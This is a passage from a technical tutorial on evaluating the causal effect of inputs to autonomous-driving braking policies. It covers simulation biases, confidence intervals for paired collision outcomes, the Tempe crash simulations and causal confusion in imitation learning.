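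How this biases an outcome effect depends on where the factual run comes from. If the factual run is the recorded drive itself, only the zeroed run can contain false collisions. A pedestrian who stepped out because the car was slowing will still step out when the car doesn't slow, so the effect of zeroing the score comes out too large. The effect can also come out too small, because if the recorded pedestrian jumped back for some unrelated reason, the replay repeats the jump at the same moment, whether or not it still helps avoid a collision.

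If the factual run is a new simulation of the policy on someone else's log, both runs can contain false collisions, and false rear-end crashes make the run that brakes less look safer. Suppose a replayed follower hits one in ten of the cars that brake at least once. In the two-step example with the score zeroed at step 1, this adds 0.087 to the probability of a collision in the factual run and 0.066 in the zeroed run. The outcome effect shrinks from 0.212 to 0.191 because the factual run is more likely to brake and so gains more false collisions.

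Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, suggest a way to use replay without assuming it is accurate. They measure how badly other road users would have to behave before a collision became likely. Their method is meant to work for insurers and regulators who can't see the car's policy, so it computes this margin for a car that doesn't react at all and for one that reacts as well as physically possible. The true margin lies between the two. An engineer could bound the result of a zeroed drive in the same way, with a pedestrian who never reacts and one who always reacts perfectly. The true result would fall outside these bounds only if a reaction made matters worse, for instance if the pedestrian jumped the wrong way.

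### Simulating traffic that reacts

*Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) describes an early example of running alternative drives in a simulator. Hart and Knoll changed the behaviour of other cars rather than the policy's inputs. Before a learned policy could merge onto a motorway, their program copied the current scene several times. In each copy, one nearby car switched to a fixed acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared, without reacting to surrounding traffic. The program then simulated one second ahead and counted collisions. If there were too many, a conventional lane-following program drove instead.

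The learned policy had a collision rate of 48% after training. When the program let it drive only if no copy produced a collision, it drove 76% of the time and had no collisions in 250 test episodes. The changed cars were deliberately unresponsive so that any difference in the policy's behaviour could be traced to the change. The method also showed which neighbours the policy responded to, by measuring how far each car's path moved when one other car's behaviour changed. The copies started from the present moment and used no evidence about what happened afterwards, so despite its name, the method estimates the effects of interventions rather than counterfactuals.

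In a zeroed drive, the traffic should normally react, and the result then depends on how it reacts. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced this model with traffic learned from recorded driving and tested the same planners with both kinds of traffic. The table gives the planners' scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

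| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed beats both the human and PlanTF with rule-based traffic but loses to both with learned traffic. Peng and colleagues attribute this to cars that follow their lane and respond only to what is directly ahead, which makes them force their way through junctions where a human would give way. Their learned traffic matched recorded driving more closely on several measures, such as the distribution of times to collision, although 4.8% of the learned vehicles left the road and none of the rule-based ones did.

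Simulated traffic that yields too readily makes the outcome effect too small, because other vehicles compensate for the car's missing braking. Traffic that can't detect anything approaching from the side makes the effect too large at junctions. Either error can exceed the effect under study, since the choice of traffic moved each of the scores above by between 8 and 17 points. Similarly, when Li and colleagues replaced their own traffic with a few vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the collision outcome flipped in about half of the episodes, though the number of vehicles changed as well as their behaviour. The easiest safeguard is to compute the outcome effect under two traffic models and check whether it appears under both.

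Another limit of simulators built from recordings is that the images get worse as the car moves away from the original camera's path, which it is likely to do in a zeroed drive. Li and colleagues therefore trust a step only when the car is within 2 or 3 metres of that path, depending on the driving system, and heading within 10 degrees of its direction. By this standard, 78% of steps and 64% of the collisions that were the car's fault were trustworthy. In the rest, the policy may have failed because the images were bad.

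### Generating the drive with a world model

A driving world model is a neural network that generates video of what the car's camera would see, given recent footage and a path for the car to follow. To generate video of a zeroed drive, an engineer would give the model the path that the policy chooses with the score set to zero. Several developers describe such videos as counterfactuals.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested that description in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* The model receives the new path and the footage up to the moment of the change, but not the footage that follows. If a car then came out of a side street in the recording, nothing in the model's input would lead it to include that car. The abduction step described earlier for individual counterfactuals is therefore missing.

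Real driving can't provide the right answer for comparison, so they used CARLA. Each of the 186 cases had three runs with the same first 1.5 seconds. In the factual run, the tested car followed its original path and an event occurred: another car emerged from a side street, cut in or braked ahead. The second run repeated the event while the tested car sped up, slowed or stopped. This was the true counterfactual. The third run used the same new path, but the event never happened. Zhang and colleagues then scored the final second of each generated video by its similarity to the last two runs:

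recovered fraction = (preference of the video − preference of the event-free run) / (preference of the true counterfactual − preference of the event-free run)

where "preference" means similarity to the true counterfactual minus similarity to the event-free run. A video that omits the event completely scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that resembles both equally scores 0.5.

They also built a simple repair that estimates the distance of every pixel in the recorded footage, moves each pixel to where it would appear from the camera's position on the new path, and uses the world model to fill in the gaps. The table shows the recovered fractions for two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld.

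| Event | Vista alone | Vista repaired | DrivingWorld alone | DrivingWorld repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

On their own, both models produced videos closer to the run in which nothing happened. The side-street cases are the cleanest test because the input footage gave no sign of the event, and the models scored lowest there. The repaired versions had information that the originals lacked, so some improvement was certain. The timing of that information mattered, since scores fell back to about 0.4 in a control experiment that used pixels from half a second too early. But pixels from a different case with a similar event still scored above 0.6, so a high recovered fraction shows only that the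 video contains a similar event, not that it is the right one. The simulator images were also unlike the models' training footage, which may have lowered both models' scores.

For a question about a recorded drive, an unrepaired world model makes the outcome effect too small, because it tends to leave out the car or pedestrian that made braking necessary, so the zeroed drive looks safe. For a question about drives that start this way in general, leaving out an event is not an error if the model generates such events as often as they really occur, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

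The repair brings back the bias of log replay, since the moved pixels show other road users doing exactly what they did in the recording. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias and limit their claims to about the first second after the change, before others have had time to react. In the logged frame, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the obstacle. If neither changes speed, they are still 10 metres apart when that second ends.

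## Putting a confidence interval on the change

The decision effect in the logged frame needs no confidence interval, because the policy outputs its probability of braking directly and repeating the calculation always gives the same change of −0.662. Most other effects are estimated from samples. An engineer who simulates 200 scenes with and without the pedestrian score would get a somewhat different change in collisions from another 200 scenes, or from a second copy of the policy trained on the same data.

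A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Its width therefore depends on what the engineer assumes would be repeated, which could be the random draws, the choice of scenes or the training of the policy.

### Actions, scenes and reruns

Suppose an auditor can see only whether the car brakes, and repeats each version of the logged frame 100 times with separate random draws. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically moves from one sample to the next, is

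√(0.931 × 0.069/100 + 0.269 × 0.731/100) = 0.051

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the auditor would report a fall of about 66 points, plus or minus 10. The engineer can read off the same quantity exactly.

Averaging over many frames brings in a second source of variation, because the effect differs from frame to frame. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for tests of language models, where the questions play the part of the frames:

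variance of the average = (variance between frames + average variance within a frame)/n

In the small training log of 100 frames, zeroing the score lowers the average probability of braking by 11.3 points. Computing the change from the policy's probabilities leaves only the variance between frames, 0.052, and gives an interval of 11.3 ± 4.5 points. Computing it from sampled actions, with the same draw in both runs, raises the total variance to 0.100 and widens the interval to ± 6.2 points. Both intervals are too narrow because they assume the frames are independent, and these frames were recorded a fraction of a second apart.

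Making the policy deterministic would also make the results steadier, but Miller advises against the equivalent step for language models because it changes the system being tested. If the car braked whenever the probability exceeded 0.5, it would brake in the logged frame whether the lamp was on or off, and the lamp's effect would drop from 0.285 to zero.

The engineer can't calculate the probability of a collision from a formula, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Running each scene K times with different random draws divides the variance within scenes by K and leaves the variance between scenes unchanged. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. If adding a new scene takes no more effort than a rerun, the new scene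 reduces the variance more.

This assumes that the engineer wants to generalise beyond these 200 scenes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough reruns, the engineer could estimate the change on these scenes alone as precisely as they liked. The intervals below are for the change in the kind of traffic the scenes came from, which is more useful to know.

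### Two hundred scenes, each run twice

An engineer simulates each of 200 scenes to the end twice, once with all inputs intact and once with the score set to zero throughout, using the same random draws in both runs.

| | Collision in zeroed run | No collision in zeroed run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in factual run | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No collision in factual run | 18 | 172 | 190 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

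Collisions rise from 10 in 200 (5%) to 26 in 200 (13%), an outcome effect of 8 percentage points. Let b be the number of scenes with a collision only in the zeroed run (18), c the number with a collision only in the factual run (2), and n the number of scenes. Then

change = (b − c)/n = 16/200 = 0.08

standard error = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = √(20 − 1.28)/200 = 0.0216

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0216, or 3.8 to 12.2 points

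Only the 20 scenes whose outcome changed appear under the square root. The 180 others matter through n alone.

If the engineer had lost track of which runs belonged together, the two collision rates would have to stand as independent samples. With p₀ for the factual rate and p₁ for the zeroed rate,

standard error = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = √(0.0475/200 + 0.1131/200) = 0.0283

which gives an interval of 2.4 to 13.6 points. Miller connects the two formulas through the correlation r between the paired outcomes:

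paired standard error = √(SE₀² + SE₁² − 2r × SE₀ × SE₁)

where SE₀ and SE₁ are the standard errors of the two rates. Here r is 0.457, because scenes that are dangerous with the score tend to be dangerous without it. To match the paired precision, independent samples would need about 343 scenes in each condition.

Using a quarter as many scenes doubles the width of the interval. With 50 scenes and the same proportions, the paired interval runs from −0.5 to 16.5 points and includes zero. Reporting this as "zeroing the score had no effect on collisions" would be wrong, because the data are also compatible with an increase of 16 points.

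Miller's sample-size formula shows how many scenes to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change δ at the 5% level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired differences)/δ²

For an effect of 8 points and the variance found here, 0.0936, this gives 115 scenes, and for an effect of 2 points, with a tenth of scenes still changing outcome, about 1,950. Unpaired comparisons need many trials even for large effects. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

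### When few scenes change

The formulas so far assume that an average of many outcomes follows a bell curve, but collisions are often too rare for that assumption to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a resampling method many people use when they distrust the bell curve, was also poorly calibrated in small samples.

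Those simulations drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, so rare events were a small part of the test. The simple interval does much worse when the true collision rate is 1%. A set of 100 scenes will contain no collision 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width at 0% and misses the true rate.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which bases each success rate on ten independent rounds of generating and training a robot policy, gives the Wilson limits as

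(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The formula moves the centre of the range towards one half and never gives a limit below 0 or above 1. For the factual runs it gives 2.7% to 9.0%, where the simple method gives 2.0% to 8.0%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for a single rate, and as a result is usually wider than necessary.

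Paired differences have improved intervals of their own. Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, collect more than a dozen, which medical statisticians use to compare two tests on the same patients. Two of the easiest add a few imaginary scenes before applying the simple formula:

(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96 × √(b + c + k − (b − c)²/(n + 2))/(n + 2)

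with k = 1 for the Agresti–Min version and k = 2 for Bonett–Price. Newcombe's method builds the interval from the Wilson limits of the two separate rates. If those limits are l₀ and u₀ for the factual rate and l₁ and u₁ for the zeroed rate,

lower limit = change − √((p₁ − l₁)² − 2r(p₁ − l₁)(u₀ − p₀) + (u₀ − p₀)²)

upper limit = change + √((u₁ − p₁)² − 2r(u₁ − p₁)(p₀ − l₀) + (p₀ − l₀)²)

The exact conditional method uses only the scenes that changed. It calculates an exact confidence interval for the share of these that got worse (18 of 20, which gives 0.683 to 0.988), then converts each limit μ into a change of (2μ − 1) × (b + c)/n.

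| Method | 95% interval, 200 scenes |
|---|---|
| Simple | 3.8 to 12.2 points |
| Agresti–Min | 3.6 to 12.2 |
| Bonett–Price | 3.5 to 12.3 |
| Newcombe | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Exact conditional | 3.7 to 9.8 |

The first four intervals hardly differ. The last extends much less far upward because it is calculated as if the proportion of scenes that change, 10%, were known exactly, when that proportion is also an estimate. So the word "exact" in its name is not a reason to prefer it.

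With fewer pairs, whether the interval includes zero can depend on the method used. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to the statistics package ratesci, gives an example with 21 pairs in which seven changed one way and one changed the other, a difference of 29 percentage points. With a correction for small samples, the simple interval runs from 4 to 53 points. Tango's method, which inverts a significance test instead of assuming a fixed standard error, gives an interval from −3 to 56. Six of the guide's eight corrected intervals include zero. An engineer who got the same result from 21 scenes and reported only the simple interval would be claiming an effect when most of the better methods don't rule out zero.

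### No collisions at all

If none of the 200 factual runs ends in a collision, the simple interval is 0 ± 0. The correct limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a run of 200 clean scenes became implausible. At a true rate p, the chance of seeing no collision is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

A record of zero collisions in 200 scenes is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 1.5%. The rule of three, which estimates this limit as 3/n, gives the same answer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that regulators still call for it when a trial has recorded no cases of a side effect. To lower the limit to one collision in a thousand, an engineer needs 3,000 scenes without a collision.

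*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. For a braking policy, the first question is whether the scenes contained anything the car could hit. Two hundred runs without a collision on an empty motorway provide almost no evidence about how the policy behaves around pedestrians.

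If the engineer zeroes the lamp in 200 scenes and every scene ends as before, the lamp could still change the outcome in up to 1.5% of such scenes. The engineer should judge what rate is low enough to call the lamp harmless before seeing the results. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) sets its threshold in advance for robots that share less information with one another than they could. It accepts a reduced policy only if the lower limit of the confidence interval for the change in success rate is no worse than −5 percentage points. A policy that matched the full one on all 3,000 test scenarios would have a lower limit of −0.23 points, even after a correction for testing 25 policies. An interval that included zero would still fail this test if it also included −10 points.

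### Scenes from the same drive

Simulated scenes often come from recorded drives, and scenes from one drive share a road, a time of day and much of the traffic. Suppose the 200 scenes come from 20 drives, ten from each. If zeroing the score causes a collision in one scene on a dark road with parked vans, it is more likely to cause one in the next scene from that drive, so the second scene adds less information than a scene from a different drive.

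The standard correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of scenes per drive and ρ is the correlation between scenes from the same drive. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the standard error grows by a factor of 1.67, from 0.0216 to 0.0362. The interval becomes 0.9 to 15.1 points, about what 71 independent scenes would give. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the value from the t-distribution for 20 drives, widens it a little further, to 0.4 to 15.6.

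The correlation that matters here is between the paired differences. A slippery road that causes collisions with and without the score raises the correlation between outcomes, but it cancels when the engineer subtracts one run from the other. Miller gives a formula that uses the differences directly and needs no separate estimate of ρ. Writing d for the difference in one scene (1, 0 or −1) and d̄ for the average,

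clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over drives of (sum of d − d̄ over the scenes in that drive)²)

If the deviations within a drive mostly have the same sign, they add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. Miller found clustered standard errors three times as large as the ordinary ones on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

An engineer who prefers to avoid formulas can bootstrap by drive:

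1. Draw 20 drives at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every pair of runs from each drive drawn, and compute the change in the collision rate.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Resampling individual scenes would bring back the error the method is meant to avoid. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises basing claims about how a robot hand handles unfamiliar objects on how many objects it has tried, regardless of how many times it grasped each one.

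Both methods need a reasonable number of drives. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems built from templates, each of which yields many near-copies. With 100 problems from 10 templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. A bootstrap by template raised that to 85%, and with 20 templates it reached 93%. On a benchmark of 40 programming tasks, all from a single code repository, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 0% of the time, because a bootstrap cannot resample variation that the data do not contain. Twenty drives from one population might give slightly better coverage than Qiu found, because the mathematics problems also fell into three difficulty levels, which left only three or four templates to resample in each level in the smallest case.

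Qiu restored most of the lost coverage by estimating the correlation ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the concentrated mathematics sets back to between 93% and 98%. A company that has tested earlier policies on many drives can do the same, but it should not borrow a value of ρ from another field, because ρ was 0.74 for templates in one of Qiu's benchmarks and 0.037 for repositories in the other.

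### Retrained copies of the policy

All of these intervals describe one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed yields a different policy, because the seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained the same driving network twelve times on the same data. In dense simulated traffic, success rates varied by up to 42% between copies, or 38% when the copies started from a network already trained on photographs. Two of the copies had learned to brake differently. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other stopped so readily that it often ran out of time. Setting the pedestrian score to zero could change outcomes by quite different amounts for those two copies, even with a narrow confidence interval for each.

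To generalise over training, the engineer treats each copy as one observation. With k copies,

interval = average effect ± t × (standard deviation of the effects)/√k

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three copies show outcome effects of 4, 8 and 12 points. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is 4. With three copies, t is 4.30, and the interval runs from −1.9 to 17.9. Five copies with the same average and spread would give 3.0 to 13.0, since t falls to 2.78.

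Driving studies seldom train enough copies of a model. *MOVER* (2026) compared a driving planner with a control for three training seeds, over 220 routes each. The planner completed 2, 1 and 5 more routes than the control, but the interval for the gain was −1.1 to 3.6 percentage points, which includes zero. Testing only the direction of the differences does not resolve this, because three results in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The paper therefore describes its gain as consistent in sign and statistically unresolved. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) masked parts of the camera image on 15,364 driving samples but used a single trained model, so even this large sample cannot show how another copy would respond.

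Variation between copies can be small. Three training runs of *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, the driving benchmark with the faulty numerical routine. But similar overall scores do not guarantee that the runs rely on each input to the same degree, since two policies can drive equally well using different inputs.

Retraining matters only for claims about the training method. An auditor who asks about the policy installed in a particular car needs to test only that policy. A manufacturer who says that "our training method produces policies that rely on the pedestrian detector" is making a claim about every policy the method produces, and testing one of them gives a sample size of one.

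### Testing many inputs

Real policies have far more than four inputs, and engineers often zero each in turn to see which ones matter. If 20 inputs have no effect on the collision rate and the engineer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

when the tests are independent. Tests that reuse the same factual runs are not independent, which changes the 64% but leaves the expected number of false findings at one.

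Using exactly the same random draws in both runs removes part of this problem, because an input that the policy ignores then changes nothing. But an input can change individual drives in both directions without changing the overall collision rate, and simulators such as CARLA do not reproduce runs exactly, as *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also notes. If 5% of outcomes flip between identical runs, an ignored input will appear to change about ten of 200 scenes, and sometimes nine of those ten will change in the same direction by chance.

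The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 inputs, each test must reach 0.25%. The matching test for paired outcomes is McNemar's, which calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each changed scene were equally likely to go either way. For a split of eighteen against two, this probability is about 0.04%, so the pedestrian score is well within the threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the less cautious mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives about 0.02%.

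We can instead correct the interval by replacing the critical value 1.96 with 3.02, which gives 1.5 to 14.5 points for the score. However, this treats the scenes as independent. With the standard error for 20 drives, the corrected interval is −2.9 to 18.9, which includes zero even though the result looked overwhelming by the simplest test. An engineer who screens many inputs therefore needs more drives.

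Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots controlled by language models, combines it with a permutation test that accounts for clusters. For driving, such a test would randomly swap the labels "factual" and "zeroed" for whole drives, recompute the change each time, and count how often the shuffled change is at least as large as the real one.

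Corrections for false findings do not correct the estimated size of the largest effect. When 20 inputs are compared, some of the largest measured change is probably due to luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which intervenes on selected parts of language models, states that its bootstrap intervals do not repeat the selection. It is cleaner to choose the input using one set of drives and measure its effect using another.

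Repeated checking causes a similar problem, because an engineer who adds scenes until the interval first excludes zero will find an effect too often. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size at once, so the engineer can stop at any time. The engineer must write down which inputs and interventions the average covers before computing anything. In experiments on neural networks, a version that adapts to the observed variance reduced the resources needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

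### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

If a simulator makes the same error in every run, adding runs narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the two-step braking example with replayed traffic, false rear-end crashes shrank the outcome effect from 21.2 to 19.1 points. A million pairs of runs would give an interval of about 0.1 points either side of 19.1, far from the true effect. For this reason, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends stating sampling uncertainty separately from uncertainty about the simulator's accuracy.

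*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which simulator error could be much larger than sampling error. It allows near-miss rates in the simulator and on the road to differ by up to 2 percentage points. A simulator that passes this check then runs 50,000 scenarios with 1,415 near misses, which gives an estimated rate of 2.83% and a 95% interval of about ± 0.15 points. The tolerated simulator error is about 14 times as large as that margin, so the real rate could be below 1%.

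Pairing real drives with simulated ones can narrow the interval. *Sim2Val* (2025) used 138 recorded junction scenes, each paired with a simulated version under the same driving policy, plus several hundred further simulations. Because the real and simulated results were correlated, it could estimate real-world distances to other road users as precisely as 807 recorded scenes would have without the simulator. Nobody has a log of ordinary street driving with the pedestrian detector forced to zero, so the real recordings for a zeroed run would have to come from a test track.

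The interval also doesn't account for the choice of baseline value. In the logged frame, setting the raw score to 0 lowers the probability of braking by 66 percentage points, and setting it to the mean lowers the probability by 53. Neither figure has any sampling error. They differ by 13 points because the interventions are different, and an interval for the effect of one gives no information about the effect of the other.

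Questions about individual collisions have the same limitation for a different reason. Of the 26 zeroed runs that ended in a collision, 18 (69%) had a factual run without one. This doesn't establish that a working detector would have prevented 69% of such collisions, because the figure depends on how the simulator shares its random draws between the two runs. The collision rates alone, 5% in the factual runs and 13% in the zeroed runs, allow anything from 62% to 100%. More scenes would only make the estimates of those two bounds more precise. An engineer who reports the bounds should put a confidence interval on each.

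### The Tempe simulations

In March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed the driving system in a Volvo XC90, and engaging it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the results in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo's simulation restores a component instead of setting an input to zero, but it addresses the same kind of counterfactual question.

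Volvo made 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, with walking speeds and crossing angles based on the vehicle's videos. In 17 of them the car avoided her, and in the other three the impact speed fell below 10 miles per hour. A reader could easily turn this into an 85% chance that Volvo's braking would have saved her, with a Wilson interval of 64% to 95%.

The formula assumes that the 20 cases are independent draws from some population, but Volvo's engineers chose them to cover a range of possible movements. If they had added ten more variations near the three that ended in a collision, the share avoided might have fallen to 17 in 30, with no change in the car, the road or the pedestrian. If they had added ten easy cases, it would have risen to 27 in 30.

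A probability would require a weight for each variation, reflecting how likely that movement was given the evidence:

probability of avoiding her = sum of (weight × 1 if avoided, 0 if not)

Weighting each of the 20 variations equally gives an estimate of 0.85. If the three collisions had a total weight of 0.5, because they lay closest to the path the sensors recorded, the estimate would be 0.5. The report gives no weights. Weighted or not, the variations reflect the investigators' uncertainty about the pedestrian's path rather than sampling error, because there was only one crash and one actual path. More simulations could not reduce that uncertainty.

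All 20 variations assume that the sensors were ideal and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. The second assumption directly affects the result, because in the simulations the car avoided her by slowing down enough for her to walk clear. A pedestrian who hesitated when she saw the headlights might still have been in its path. The car was also near the limit of the system's speed range. Volvo's pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 miles per hour, and in the actual crash the car approached at 45 and hit her at 39.

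The simulations are still useful evidence. They show that, if the sensors worked, braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when the model predicted that Volvo's system would act, would have prevented the collision for many plausible pedestrian movements and made it much slower for the rest. NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads, a conclusion that doesn't require a percentage.

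## What tests of driving systems have found

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Training software adjusts the policy until its actions match those recorded while a person or a program drove. A policy can match the recordings closely and still drive badly, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains with an example. Two networks of the same design learn from the same recordings. Network A's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Network B's images are the same, but with the dashboard masked. Both networks match the recordings, but only network B drives well on the road. Network A has learned to brake when the indicator is on. Because the indicator comes on only after the car has braked, a pedestrian in the road doesn't make network A start braking.

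The lamp L in the small policy can cause the same problem. Suppose another policy swaps the weights of the score and the lamp, so its sum contains 2s + 4L instead of 4s + 2L. The speed is 10 and the gap is 20 throughout.

| Situation | Braking with 4s + 2L | Braking with 2s + 4L |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected, lamp off | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Score 0.9, lamp lit (the logged frame) | 0.931 | 0.943 |
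| Score 0.9, lamp still off | 0.646 | 0.231 |
| Nobody detected, lamp lit | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The policies nearly agree when the score and the lamp match, as in 88 of the 100 frames of the small training log, so comparing them with the recordings would hardly tell them apart. On the road, the exchanged policy starts braking for a newly detected pedestrian less than a quarter of the time, and it tends to keep braking after the pedestrian has gone. Zeroing the lamp in the logged frame does distinguish the policies, because it lowers the probability of braking by 0.285 in the original policy and by 0.711 in the exchanged one.

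### The experiments behind the brake lamp

The two networks are an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They gave one policy the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. The other policy got random noise instead, or the unmodified screen. Both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly, but the policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better than the other policy but played worse.

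The driving figures come from an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to compare policies with and without a record of the car's own past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

These figures describe whole drives. The numbers after ± are spreads, which readers can't convert into confidence intervals without knowing the number of runs. The difference in collisions is smaller than the larger of the two spreads, so the table is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, which plot averages and standard deviations over five runs.

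Statistics from the recordings could not identify the harmful input. In the hill-climbing task, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, which falls between the values for the two real causes, 0.377 and 0.707. De Haan and colleagues therefore intervened on the inputs. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs set to zero, and gave it an additional input marking which ones were missing. They then ran the network with different subsets, recorded the reward, and kept the inputs that went with high rewards. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this method found the correct inputs within tens of runs. It also avoids the problem of unfamiliar baseline values, because the network was trained with inputs set to zero.

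### Reliance and justified reliance

A large decision effect shows that a policy relies on an input, but the reliance may still be sensible. If the detector loses a pedestrian for one frame, the small policy brakes with probability 0.269 when the lamp is lit and 0.047 when it is off. The lamp then works as a short-term memory during the dropout. The same term in the formula is harmful when a pedestrian first appears and the lamp is off. To decide whether the reliance is justified, an engineer needs to know how often each situation occurs and what happens over the whole drive, preferably compared with a policy trained without the lamp.

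A small effect is just as easy to misread, because another input may be enough to produce the same output, as when either the score or the lamp could make the car brake. If the policy also received a signal that the car was slowing down, and added 2 to its sum whenever the lamp, this signal or both were on, zeroing the lamp alone would have no effect while the signal was on.

Real policies often have such substitutes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that receive several past observations, infer the previous action from how those observations change, and learn to repeat it. Such a policy has no single "previous action" input that an engineer could set to zero. In the related inertia problem, a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026)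 describes errors of this kind as a persistent risk in imitation learning. Most of the remedies it lists were designed for one form of the error, and nobody has shown that they work on another.

### CADET: influence checked against physics

To separate justified from unjustified reliance automatically, an auditor needs some independent standard for what ought to matter. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, use physics. Their method examines planners, which are driving policies that output a path for the next few seconds, and it requires no retraining. For each detected object, it computes

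influence = change in the path when the object is removed / largest such change in the frame

plausibility = detection confidence × max(path relevance, urgency) × class weight

score = influence × (1 − plausibility) × (1 + λ × variation across conditions)

Path relevance measures how much the object overlaps the corridor the car is about to drive through. Urgency is 1 minus the ratio of the time to collision to a maximum time, limited to between 0 and 1. The class weight raises the plausibility of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The last factor in the score, with weight λ, detects objects whose influence changes with the weather or the time of day. If the plausibility is 0.6 or more, the method sets the score to zero. It flags any object that scores above 0.5.

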